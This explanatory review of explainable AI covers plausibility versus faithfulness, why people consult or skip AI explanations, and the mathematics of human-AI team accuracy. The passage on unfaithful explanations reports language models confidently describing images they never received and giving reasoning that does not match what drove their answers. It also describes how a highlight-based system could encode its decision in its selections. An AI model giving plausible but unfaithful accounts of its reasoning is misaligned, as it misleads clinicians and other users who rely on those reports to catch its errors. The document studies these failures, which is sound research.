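# Why people check AI explanations, and whether their reasons for checking help them notice misleading ones

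## What counts as an AI explanation, and how can one mislead?

An AI explanation is information presented with an AI system's output as the reason for that output. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays may report a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and colour the part of the image that contributed most to that result. The colour shows a doctor where to look, and the doctor may doubt the report if the colour lies over the shoulder instead of the edge of the lung. The field that develops such displays is called explainable AI, but the idea is older than the name. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had an explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*).

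People consult explanations because the AI has contradicted them, because they suspect bias, or because they want to confirm its suggestion or learn. The explanation they find may not describe the system. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. A made-up reason would hardly count under that definition. A looser definition, which includes anything a system presents as its reason, is better suited to studying misleading explanations because readers often cannot tell a made-up reason from a real one.

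### The forms an explanation takes

The coloured X-ray is an example of feature attribution, which scores or highlights how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Grad-CAM is a common way to produce these heatmaps for images. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) applied it to a network they had trained on about 76,000 chest X-rays from one American hospital. The network reduces each image to a grid of ten by ten cells and records how strongly each of 1,024 learned visual patterns appears in each cell. Grad-CAM works out how much each pattern raises the score for a given finding and uses that as the pattern's weight. It then adds up the weighted patterns in each cell, discards negative totals, and stretches the grid over the X-ray to form the heatmap. Other methods alter the input. LIME, for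 example, repeatedly blanks out patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Feature attribution can also highlight words in a text or rank items in a loan application, such as income and job tenure.

A system can also show similar cases, such as earlier X-rays that resemble the new one and have known diagnoses. A counterfactual example shows a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected loan applicant who learns that an income above $3,000 would have led to approval. For a scan, the counterfactual would be an altered image in which the program no longer detects the finding.

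Written reasons support an AI's answer in sentences, for instance by describing where in the lung a finding lies and how large it is. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. In the experiments reported in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists received either only a list of predicted abnormalities or the model's complete rationale with a structured report. Those who had only a label such as "pneumothorax" still had to re-examine the image to locate and describe the finding.

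Heatmaps are the most common type of explanation in the medical research. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Feature attribution appeared in 37 of them and examples, including counterfactuals, in 11. Clinicians seem to prefer other kinds of explanation to heatmaps. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, who rated heatmaps 2.7 out of 5 for understandability, below the 3.2 they gave to no explanation. They gave 4.2 to a box around the abnormality together with a written report.

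### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be easy to understand without being true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, and later work has kept the distinction. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable an explanation seems to its reader, while faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the output. A heatmap centred on the lung is plausible to a doctor because a doctor would look there, but it is faithful only if that region drove the score.

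Language models provide an extreme example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without attaching them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and their descriptions of medical images leaned towards disease. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without access to any X-ray, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, and its reasoning was in some cases indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Supplying the image does not remove the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one medical model trained with reinforcement learning on images often made claims about what a scan showed, and in 61% of the responses containing such claims,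 its answer stayed the same whatever the image contained.

This is partly because a component trained on human-written explanations learns to produce text that resembles them, but this training doesn't tie the text to the computation behind the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly argued that research and training for language models in general had favoured explanations that satisfy people over explanations that describe the model.

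An explanation can also be faithful to the model but implausible as a reason for its prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians with chest X-rays and, in some cases, a deliberately biased model. The researchers had trained one such model to predict age and then presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. The heatmaps were faithful to the model, but they showed an implausible basis for diagnosing pneumonia, which should have made the clinicians suspicious. The biased models still lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps did not restore it.

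When a doctor does notice an odd heatmap, the model may have relied on the wrong thing, or the explanation method may have misrepresented a model that relied on the right thing. The doctor cannot tell which by looking at the heatmap, an ambiguity that Nauta and colleagues draw from earlier work.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead if readers take it to mean something else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined text classifiers with two components, one that selects words and another that sees only those words. The selected words, shown to readers as highlights, are provably the second component's whole input, so readers naturally assume that their meaning decided the outcome. But the first component could decide the answer itself and encode it in its selection, for example by selecting commas for one answer and full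 stops for another. To test this possibility, the researchers tried to guess a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. For one system, they guessed correctly on 69% of film reviews, where chance would give 50%. This shows that the system's design left room for such a code, but not that the system used one.

### Three kinds of false belief

A misleading explanation is one that is likely to leave its reader with a false belief about the answer, the model or the subject matter. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) make nearly the same distinctions in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They reviewed 32 experimental papers and found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned where the model errs, what it would predict, or what the true answer is.

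A doctor's first concern is usually *whether the answer is right*, and a sensible-looking heatmap is weak evidence of that. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that Chapagai and colleagues' two networks flagged, depending on network and hospital, were false alarms. The researchers measured how much each heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct flags from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For the network described above, the result was 0.48 at the hospital that supplied the training data, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 at two hospitals in Hanoi. The heatmaps were hardly faulty, since in this type of network a heatmap is the score spread out over the image. When the network raises a confident false alarm, something in the chest has usually triggered it, so the heatmap highlights the same region as it would for a real finding. However, concentration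 on the chest is a crude measure of plausibility, and no doctors took part, so the study doesn't show how doctors would have reacted.

An explanation can mislead people about what a model used even if every statement in it is true. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant to earn more, stay longer in a job and borrow less. Each part of the advice may be accurate, but the bank has withheld a shorter counterfactual, which is that the system would have approved the same application from a man. The applicant therefore doesn't learn that the model used her gender.

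An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead readers about the subject matter. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a review, describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and gave heavy weight to visits from a priest. An explanation that lists the visit accurately reports what the model used, and the visit may well help to predict death. But a reader who takes it as information about how the illness progresses has learned something false. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish why a credit system refused a loan from why the applicant is a poor risk.

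The same explanation can inform a reader about one of these matters and mislead them about another, so how we judge it should depend on what the reader wanted to know. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that for an isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person check the answer.

### What readers do with right and wrong answers

These are the likely results if the doctor has only the AI's answer and explanation to go on, and treats a plausible explanation as a sign that the answer is right.

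| | Plausible explanation | Implausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer is right** | Accepts a right answer | Doubts a right answer and may reject it |
| **AI's answer is wrong** | Accepts a wrong answer | Has a reason for doubt and may catch the error |

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge AI suggestions about chest X-rays. The experiment used a similar grid, but sorted explanations by factual correctness, as rated by radiologists, rather than plausibility. The results still broadly matched the table. Compared with no explanation, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9% when a poor one accompanied a right answer or a good one accompanied a wrong answer. When the AI's answer was wrong but its written reasons were comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation.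 The bottom right cell is the least secure of the four, because Jabbour's clinicians saw implausible heatmaps and their accuracy did not recover.

Following the AI when it is wrong is called overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting the AI when it is right. In an example from Kayser and colleagues, the AI correctly identified aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) but offered poor explanations, and participants did worse than they had with no explanation. Doctors could avoid either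 error by always accepting or always rejecting the AI's suggestions, but that would expose them to the other error.

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. If a doctor reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and an AI reads 85 correctly, a doctor who always defers to the AI will also score 85, which is better than the doctor alone but no better than the AI. To reach 90, the doctor must overrule the AI on at least five of its fifteen errors, and on more than five if the doctor also rejects some of its right answers. Chen and colleagues argue that explanations cannot produce complementary performance by themselves, because they come from the model and contain no independent information about where it fails. The reader must also know something about the subject.

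Only six of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review explicitly measured whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting AI errors. Of those six, two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

### One-step and two-step experiments

An experiment's design limits what it can show about reliance. Kayser and colleagues used a one-step design, in which participants saw the X-ray, the patient's background, the AI's suggestion and any explanation all at once, and then gave their only answer. If a participant agreed with a wrong suggestion of pneumonia, the AI may have persuaded them, or they may have read the X-ray that way on their own. With this design, researchers can compare average accuracy with and without explanations, but they cannot tell whether a particular participant changed their mind.

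In a two-step design, people answer first, then see the AI's suggestion, then give a final answer. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, used a version of this design with 231 physicians in Turkish emergency departments. The physicians first said whether a plain X-ray showed a pneumothorax. They then saw the same image with the software's box and confidence score, and said whether they would order a CT scan. In the subtle cases, physicians first answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, and in 211 of these they then said they would order a scan. A one-step experiment could not have produced that figure. However, the second question differed from the first, and the AI's output was correct in every case, so the experiment could not show whether physicians would abandon a right answer for a wrong one. A change between the two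 answers also does not show what the physician wanted from the box and the score.

The suggestion and the explanation usually arrive together, so it is unclear which of them influenced the person. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* separates them by having clinicians choose an insulin dose three times, first unaided, then after seeing the AI's dose, and finally after seeing an explanation as well. For ten cases, the researchers made the explanation faulty by shuffling which patient factor went with which contribution to the dose, and they did not tell the clinicians. Clinicians already knew the AI's dose when they made their second choice, so any change between the second and third choices can be attributed to the explanation more safely than a change in a two-step experiment, where the suggestion and explanation appear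 together. A two-step experiment can also test the explanation's effect by giving a comparison group the suggestion without the explanation.

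## Why do people consult AI explanations, and when do they skip them?

Most of what researchers know about why people consult AI explanations comes from asking them. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. The researchers call a person's reason for checking an explanation an "explanation goal".

The interviews used illustrated stories about four tasks. An AI estimated the price of the participant's house, predicted their risk of diabetes, drove a car they might buy, or identified birds while they prepared for a biology exam. Each story then gave a possible reason to want an explanation, such as a difference between the AI's price and the participant's own estimate. The interviewer asked whether the participant would accept the AI's help, whether they needed an explanation, and what it should contain. Participants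 then saw cards showing twelve kinds of information, including similar cases, decision rules and the AI's accuracy. They chose and ranked the cards they found most useful for each reason, and could alter cards or draw new ones.

### Verifying the AI and improving one's own results

Jin and colleagues took eleven motives from earlier research. In the interviews, ten of them fell into two groups:

- Verifying the AI: deciding how far to trust it, making sure that it is safe, detecting bias, and resolving a disagreement with it.
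- Improving one's own results or skills: changing the predicted outcome, learning from the AI, telling similar cases apart, discussing a decision with others, writing a report, and balancing conflicting aims.

The eleventh motive was to check a prediction the participant had expected. It could belong to either group because some participants wanted more confidence in the prediction and others wanted to improve on it.

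Verification tended to come before other motives. One participant said that once they trusted the software, they would stop asking why it predicted diabetes and ask how to reduce the risk. However, the study cannot show how common each motive is, because the researchers supplied the motives and did not pair every motive with every task. For example, only the bird story involved learning, and bias in the car story meant driving worse at night or in bad weather.

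Participants' interest in explanations depended heavily on whether the prediction surprised them. After an unexpected prediction, most wanted an explanation to find out why the AI's prediction differed from theirs and decide which was right. Many asked for a list of the main factors to compare with their own, and some would have checked whether the AI lacked information they had. A minority saw no need for an explanation. Some were confident in their own judgement and lost trust in the AI, while others would have asked a human expert.

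Participants were less interested in an explanation when the AI's prediction matched what they expected. Some would have accepted the prediction without any reasons, and one said that checking the reasons would be a waste of time. The few who still wanted an explanation had a use for it, such as justifying the price of a house to a buyer.

People who check an explanation because they disagree with the AI do not necessarily read it critically. One participant expected that going through the cards would leave them "extremely convinced" that the AI knew what it was talking about. Another said that if the AI were highly certain, they would want to know why their own estimate was wrong.

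In 231 of 279 responses, participants said the cards they had chosen would serve the motive. But the cards were mock-ups that showed hand-picked factors instead of a real system's output. Participants were judging how useful an explanation looked, and could not find out whether it was faithful or misled them.

### What designers and psychologists add

Designers of AI products describe similar motives. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what their products' users wanted to understand. The interviewees' answers covered all four motives that matter most for misleading explanations.

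| Motive | What laypeople said in the *EUCA* interviews | What designers at IBM reported |
|---|---|---|
| The AI contradicts the user | Most wanted to know why | Users ask "why" after surprising output |
| The user wants to confirm the AI's suggestion | Interest fell, but a few wanted more confidence | Explanations can make users more confident in a decision they share with the AI |
| The user suspects bias | They asked whether the training data included people like them | Users ask about biases and important subgroups in the data |
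| The user wants to learn | They wanted varied material, from an AI they could rely on | Similar cases give users of a natural-resources tool clues for their own research |

In one study, most of the laypeople wanted to know how accurate the AI was before they would trust it, whereas the designers in the other study repeatedly ranked questions about performance last. The designers worried that lay users would struggle to interpret performance figures, and that a system's accuracy in use might differ from its accuracy in tests. The laypeople were also imagining an AI that was new to them, while many of the designers worked on established products.

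The designers also reported motives missing from the *EUCA* list. Some users wanted to adapt their behaviour to the AI, such as clinicians who would write their notes differently if they knew how the system extracted information from them. Others wanted to correct the system. One designer who worked on supply chains said the reason for a predicted delay determines what the user does next. Users can do nothing about the weather, but a phone call may solve a smaller problem.

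These accounts of what users want come from designers at a single company. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) reports that researchers found eleven more questions when they tried Liao and colleagues' list on people operating an AI system. Several were about basic use of the software, such as what a button did, whether the system could handle the user's files, and how many images it could recommend. People new to a system may need to know what it can do before they have any reason to ask why it gave a particular answer.

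Psychologists studied why people ask each other for explanations long before this work on AI, and Tim Miller (2018) reviews their research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. In one of the main accounts, Bertram Malle argues that people ask in order to find meaning, which involves reconciling contradictions in what they know, and to manage social interaction, which involves reaching a shared understanding or influencing what others believe, feel and do. Someone surprised by a diabetes prediction would be looking for meaning, while a seller who wants reasons to give to a buyer is managing a social interaction.

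Tania Lombrozo emphasises that explanations help people learn by forming better models of how things come about, which they can then use. Miller connects this with the older idea that people seek explanations to predict and control what happens, and with evidence that they tend to ask about events they find abnormal. On both accounts, surprise matters because a surprising event contradicts what a person believes and shows them that they have something to learn.

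Surprise also affects what people ask. Miller concludes from the research that people usually want to know why something happened instead of what they expected, and rarely ask only why it happened. A seller who expected an estimate of $650,000 and sees $580,000 wants to know what accounts for the difference. Some philosophers make an exception for curiosity, where a person may simply want to know how a fact fits into the world. This exception may apply to some people who consult an AI to learn.

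Lombrozo also lists persuasion and assigning blame among the functions of explanation, and notes that the explainer and the listener may have different goals. Miller applies this to AI. If the goal is to make people trust a system, a convincing explanation might work better than one that is more likely to be true. A reader who wants to understand a decision would then receive an explanation chosen for its plausibility, and wanting to understand would not protect them from being misled by it.

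### Where the motives overlap

The same person can move between the four motives in the table while reading a single explanation. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to discuss imagined systems for credit scoring, job applications, stroke diagnosis and law enforcement. Participants wanted explanations so that they could find errors in their data, appeal against a decision, expose discrimination, and learn how to do better next time. A rejected applicant may want to do all of these, and may not know which is relevant until they have read the explanation.

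Disagreement and confirmation are both forms of verification that require the person to have a view of their own, and they differ mainly in what the person believed beforehand. One *EUCA* participant said they lacked the medical knowledge to judge the reasoning behind a diabetes prediction, even if the AI revealed it, so knowing its accuracy would be enough. A layperson in that position cannot disagree with the AI on the merits or independently confirm its suggestion.

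People who suspect bias may also be trying to verify a prediction. In the diabetes story, a woman worried that researchers had mostly studied men, which could make the prediction less accurate for her. Other participants wanted the AI to take ethnicity and age into account because these affect the risk of the disease. They were asking whether the prediction was right for people like them. A job applicant may instead want to know whether the system treated them fairly, which an accurate prediction would not settle.

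People often want to learn from an AI after disagreeing with it. One participant in the house story thought the AI might be considering things that had never occurred to them. But people who want to learn from an AI usually trust it already, so they probably look less hard for errors than people trying to settle a dispute, although the interviews did not test this.

Because of these overlaps, participants who are shown the same wrong prediction in an experiment may have different motives. Some may want to defend their own answer, others to find the AI's mistake, and others to learn what they missed. Researchers can only infer the motive from the situation unless they assign one or ask about it.

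### Why people skip explanations

People often have sensible reasons for not reading an explanation. Participants in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops saw no need for one when they already knew the reason or found it obvious, as with a fine for running a red light. They also said an explanation might come at a bad time or be too hard to understand. In some of the same situations, they would not demand one from a human either. Some were satisfied with proven accuracy, including one participant who did not necessarily need to know how a system worked if it was right in 19 cases out of 20.

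Reading explanations also takes time. A designer told Liao and colleagues that doctors cared most about an uninterrupted workflow, and that explanations disrupted it. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, compare people who ignore AI explanations with people who skip privacy policies. They argue that motivation and prior knowledge determine whether someone looks for an explanation, so an incentive to learn or a lack of time can change whether they look.

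Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein proposed a more general theory in 2020. In their framework, information can have three kinds of value:

- Instrumental value, if it helps a person to decide or act.
- Hedonic value, if it makes them feel better.
- Cognitive value, if it improves their understanding of something they care about.

Each value can be positive, negative or zero. People seek information when they expect it to have positive value, avoid it when they expect negative value, and are indifferent when they expect none. The three values can conflict. For example, an explanation of why someone's diabetes risk is high may tell them what to change and help them understand the disease, but it may also frighten them.

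*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies the framework to AI and emphasises that people misjudge all three values. Users who trust automation too much may see no use in an explanation. Users who have worked with an assistant for weeks may wrongly believe they already understand it. Someone planning their finances may skip a passage about the AI's limitations because reading it would make them anxious, and by the same reasoning a person may avoid an explanation that could reveal unfairness. People can also seek too much explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a user keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the forecast will help prevent the outcome, though nothing they do can change it.

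This is a position paper with imagined examples, and one of its predictions seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' *EUCA* interviews. Beretta and Rinzivillo expect confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs) to draw users towards explanations of recommendations they agree with. Participants in the *EUCA* interviews said that agreeing made them less interested in explanations. Both could be true of different people, and measuring how long people read explanations after agreeing and after disagreeing would help to show which is more common.

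Researchers can also use the framework to explain either result afterwards. If a user reads the explanation, they can say the user expected it to support their view, and if the user skips it, they can say the user expected to learn nothing new. To test the framework, researchers would have to measure what people expect from an explanation before those people decide whether to open it.

### What people do when they have the choice

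Interview answers are a weak guide to what people will do. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which asking people about explanations can distort their answers. If researchers offer a particular explanation, people tend to accept it because doing so seems to have no downside. If researchers ask an open question, people have to imagine what they might have wanted. Both problems could have affected the *EUCA* interviews, which began with open questions about imagined situations and then offered participants a set of cards.

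Deters and colleagues asked 66 people to recall moments when they had needed an explanation of software they had recently used, and to describe what they had been doing and how they had felt. The researchers hope that software could detect such moments from behaviour, such as repeated errors or going back and forth between pages. Real episodes are better evidence than imagined ones, but people may misremember them, and the survey covered software in general, not AI in particular.

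The best evidence comes from recording whether people open explanations when they don't have to. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) reports a study of a tutoring system that gave hints. The 24 participants who could ask for explanations opened them for about three quarters of the hints on average. They were more interested in why they had received a hint than in how the system had produced it, although the position of each page in the menus also affected what they opened. Eye-tracking showed that the time spent looking at explanations ranged across participants from less than a second to 140 seconds per hint.

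A later study, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), found less interest in explanations. Only 7 of the 16 users who had to open them themselves did so. For another group, the system displayed the first page automatically, and these users paid it about as much attention as those who had chosen to open it. This suggests that some people will read an explanation they are shown but would not have looked for. Both samples were small, however, and study participants may have more time to read than a doctor with patients waiting.

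Outside the laboratory, some people check explanations even when nothing has surprised them. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) interviewed people who had used a system that made changes according to their preferences and kept a log of its actions. Two users looked through the log to see whether the system was behaving as they expected, and one of them described skimming only a few entries. Two others used it only to check that the system had recorded their own inputs. The first two were looking for something to disagree with before any disagreement with the AI had arisen. An experiment that studied only people's reactions to surprising answers would miss this motive.

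People may also open an explanation without reading it closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) analysed a two-step experiment and found that participants often did not read the explanations in detail. The researchers suggest a comparison with language models that cite sources, where people may consider the presence of a source but not its contents. If people treat explanations this way, a misleading one could reassure someone who has hardly looked at it.

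Anthropic's *AI fluency index* analysed nearly 10,000 anonymised conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations, but they were 3.1 percentage points less likely to ask Claude to explain its rationale and 3.7 points less likely to check facts.

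The drop may mean that people are less inclined to question a product that looks finished. But people who ask for code can test it by running it, and the conversation would not show that. The tasks also differed, so the artifact itself may not have caused the drop. Requests for a rationale are also hard to interpret, because a user who asks Claude to explain itself may think it is wrong or may want to learn how to do the task.

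## What must an explanation track to serve a given purpose?

People usually consult an explanation with a hypothesis in mind: that the AI is wrong, that it is right, or that it has treated them unfairly. The explanation can help only if it tends to look different when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Similarly, if a medical test came back positive for every patient, a doctor could learn nothing from a positive result.

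Jin, Li and Hamarneh apply a similar standard in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023, last revised 2025; original title: *The XAI alignment problem*). Weina Jin, the first author, also led the *EUCA* interviews. They argue that developers should stop selecting or tuning explanation methods for plausibility. AI systems make mistakes, so an explanation should look convincing when the prediction is sound and unconvincing when it is not. A developer who makes every explanation look convincing removes this difference. On this view, an explanation is useful to the extent that its plausibility correlates with whatever the reader is trying to find out.

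### The dispute over plausibility

Many researchers treat plausibility as desirable in itself. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it necessary for every purpose an explanation can have, including removing bias. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, also includes plausibility among its standard aims, because people more easily accept and interpret explanations that match what they know.

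This makes some sense, since a doctor can do little with scattered coloured dots that correspond to nothing in the anatomy. Jin and colleagues accept that plausible features help people understand an explanation, but deny that understanding requires them. They imagine an AI that distinguishes bees from flies. If it highlights parts of the image that mean nothing to readers, they cannot follow the explanation. The developer could highlight more familiar parts instead, or keep the same highlights and add a written description of what they contain. No readers tried either version.

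Two kinds of training can also make explanations more plausible. Developers may train a model to rely on the features an expert would use, and its explanations will then look more plausible because the model has improved. Or they may train the explanation method to display those features, which leaves the model unchanged. Jin and colleagues object only to the second practice, and argue that its defenders often credit it with the benefits of the first.

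The paper distinguishes trust in a system from trust in each of its predictions. Theories of trust between people suggest that we come to trust others partly by learning to predict what they will do, including when they will let us down. An explanation that lowers a user's trust in a poor prediction may therefore raise their trust in the system over time. Some developers hope that convincing explanations will build trust, but a user who keeps finding errors behind them may give up on the system. The paper's argument is plausible, but it rests on theories of human relationships rather than a study that followed AI users over time.

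### What each motive requires

Jin and colleagues list several purposes of explanation, including verifying decisions, detecting bias and bugs, and discovering new knowledge. They argue that each purpose requires a different correlation between explanation quality and prediction quality. If the same holds for the four motives, an explanation must track a different signal to serve each one.

| Motive | What the person wants to find out | When the explanation should look implausible |
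|---|---|---|
| The AI contradicts the user | Which of the two is right | When the AI is wrong and the user is right |
| The user wants to confirm the AI's suggestion | Whether an answer they already favour is right | When both are wrong |
| The user suspects bias | Whether the model relied on something it should not have used | When it did, even if its answer is right |
| The user wants to learn | Whether the pattern described holds in the world | When the pattern is false, even if the AI's answer is right |

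People need different things from an explanation when they disagree with an AI than when they want to confirm its answer. Suppose an AI reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and a doctor reads 70 correctly, each scan has only two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 38 scans, and the AI will be right on about 24 of those and the doctor on about 14. They will agree on the other 62, and both will be wrong on about 6 of those.

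After a disagreement, the doctor needs an explanation that distinguishes the 24 scans from the 14. After an agreement, the doctor is looking for 6 errors among 62 scans and has already made the same errors. An explanation method could do well at one task and badly at the other, and a single correlation across all 100 scans would not show the difference.

To help someone check for bias, an explanation must track the reasons the model used, not whether its answer is correct. A lender's model may correctly predict that an applicant will default, but base that prediction partly on a postcode that serves as a proxy for ethnicity. An explanation method that looks convincing whenever the answer is right would help a loan officer check the prediction, but it would hide the use of the postcode from an applicant checking for discrimination. Even with an explanation that is faithful to the model, the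 applicant would need to recognise the postcode as a suspicious reason.

Learning fits the scheme least well. People who want to learn often don't yet know what a good reason looks like, and a true pattern may seem implausible to them because it is new. The most valuable cases for discovery may be those where the AI is right for a reason nobody expected. Learners who accepted or dismissed explanations by how plausible they seemed would miss those cases and mostly confirm what they already believed. They need some other check, such as an expert's opinion or new data.

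### When explanations can make a team more accurate

In verification, the signal is simply whether the AI is right, which makes it possible to calculate what an explanation can achieve. Jin and colleagues prove two theorems about complementary performance, where a human-AI team outperforms both of its members. Both can be derived from four quantities:

- *a*, the AI's accuracy
- *h*, the person's accuracy without the AI
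- *c*, the share of the AI's correct answers that the person accepts
- *w*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts

If the AI is right and the person accepts its answer, the team is right. This happens in a share *ac* of cases. If the AI is wrong and the person accepts its answer, the team is wrong. When the person rejects the AI's answer, they use their own, which is right with probability *h*. They reject a correct answer in a share *a*(1 − *c*) of cases and a wrong one in a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*). The team's accuracy is therefore:

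*ac* + *h*[*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)]

The first theorem shows that a person and an AI together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone if the person accepts answers based on how plausible their explanations are, and plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right. The person then accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so a single acceptance rate *b* can replace both *c* and *w*. This reduces the formula to *ab* + *h*(1 − *b*), a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and the person's, which can't exceed the higher of the two. If the AI is more accurate, persuasive explanations can improve the team's accuracy by raising *b*, but the team does best when the person accepts every answer and so contributes nothing.

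The second theorem gives the conditions under which a team can do better. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person. Compared with accepting every answer, rejecting some of them costs the team whenever the AI was right and the person is wrong, and benefits it whenever the AI was wrong and the person is right. The team outperforms the AI if the benefit is larger:

*h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) > *a*(1 − *h*)(1 − *c*)

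If the person is at least as accurate as the AI, the team has to be more accurate than the person instead. It is if accepting the AI's answers corrects more errors than it introduces, that is, if *ac*(1 − *h*) > *hw*(1 − *a*).

The table shows this calculation for 100 scans, assuming the AI is right 80% of the time and the doctor 70% of the time. In both columns, the doctor accepts 90% of the AI's correct answers.

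| | Doctor accepts 90% of wrong answers | Doctor accepts 40% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers that the doctor rejects | 8 | 8 |
| Of these, scans the doctor then gets wrong | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Wrong AI answers that the doctor rejects | 2 | 12 |
| Of these, scans the doctor then gets right | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Team's accuracy | 0.79 | 0.86 |

A doctor who accepts every answer scores 0.80, so the doctor in the left-hand column would do slightly better by never overruling the AI. But if a doctor accepts 90% of the correct answers, the team outperforms the AI when the doctor catches only a little more than one error in six, which means accepting fewer than about 83% of the wrong answers.

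The same example shows how strong a correlation the team needs. In the right-hand column, the doctor accepts 80% of the answers, and the correlation between accepting an answer and its being right is 0.5. At that acceptance rate, any correlation above about 0.13 would be enough, and 0.3 would give the team an accuracy of about 0.83. But these correlations are between correctness and the doctor's decisions to accept answers. If the doctor pays little attention to the explanation, the explanation's plausibility must be much more strongly correlated with correctness to have the same effect.

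Jin and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly drawn plausibility scores. When the scores tended to be higher for correct predictions, many of the simulated teams achieved complementary performance, and these were the teams the second theorem predicted would do so. No team did when the scores were unrelated to correctness. Complementary performance was also easier to achieve when the person and the AI were about equally accurate. However, the simulated people answered with a preset accuracy, so these results confirm the algebra but cannot show whether real people behave as the algebra requires.

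### Where the theorems can fail

The proofs assume that when people reject the AI's answer, they are right at their average rate. This is unlikely for anyone who has some idea of their own strengths.

Suppose that half of the scans are routine and half show rare conditions. The doctor reads 90% of the routine scans correctly and 50% of the rare ones, which again averages 70%. The AI reads 80% of each kind correctly. The doctor ignores the AI on routine scans and always accepts its answer on rare ones, perhaps because they know too little about rare conditions to find fault with any explanation. They therefore accept half of the AI's correct answers and half of its wrong ones, so their acceptance is unrelated to whether the AI is right. The formula predicts an accuracy of 75%, but the team's actual accuracy is 85% (the average of 90% and 80%), which is higher than either the doctor's or the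 AI's alone.

The impossibility theorem is therefore false without the extra assumption. It holds for someone who is equally likely to accept the AI's answer in every case, a narrower result that the paper adapts from work by Kate Donahue and colleagues. The example also gives designers of explanations little encouragement. The team does better because the doctor defers to the AI where the doctor is weak, but the doctor still accepts every mistake the AI makes about a rare condition.

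The same assumption can make an explanation appear more useful than it is. A doctor might find an explanation plausible whenever the AI's answer matches their own, and implausible whenever it doesn't. With the earlier figures and only two possible answers, this doctor would accept 70% of the AI's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The formula gives an accuracy of about 0.83, which would be complementary performance. But the doctor always ends up with their original answer, so their accuracy remains 0.70.

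For this doctor, plausibility correlates at about 0.33 with the AI's correctness, even though the explanation contributes nothing. The correlation arises because two independent readers who agree are more likely to be right than two who disagree. To find out whether plausibility helps people catch errors, researchers have to measure it separately for cases where the person and the AI initially agreed and cases where they initially disagreed.

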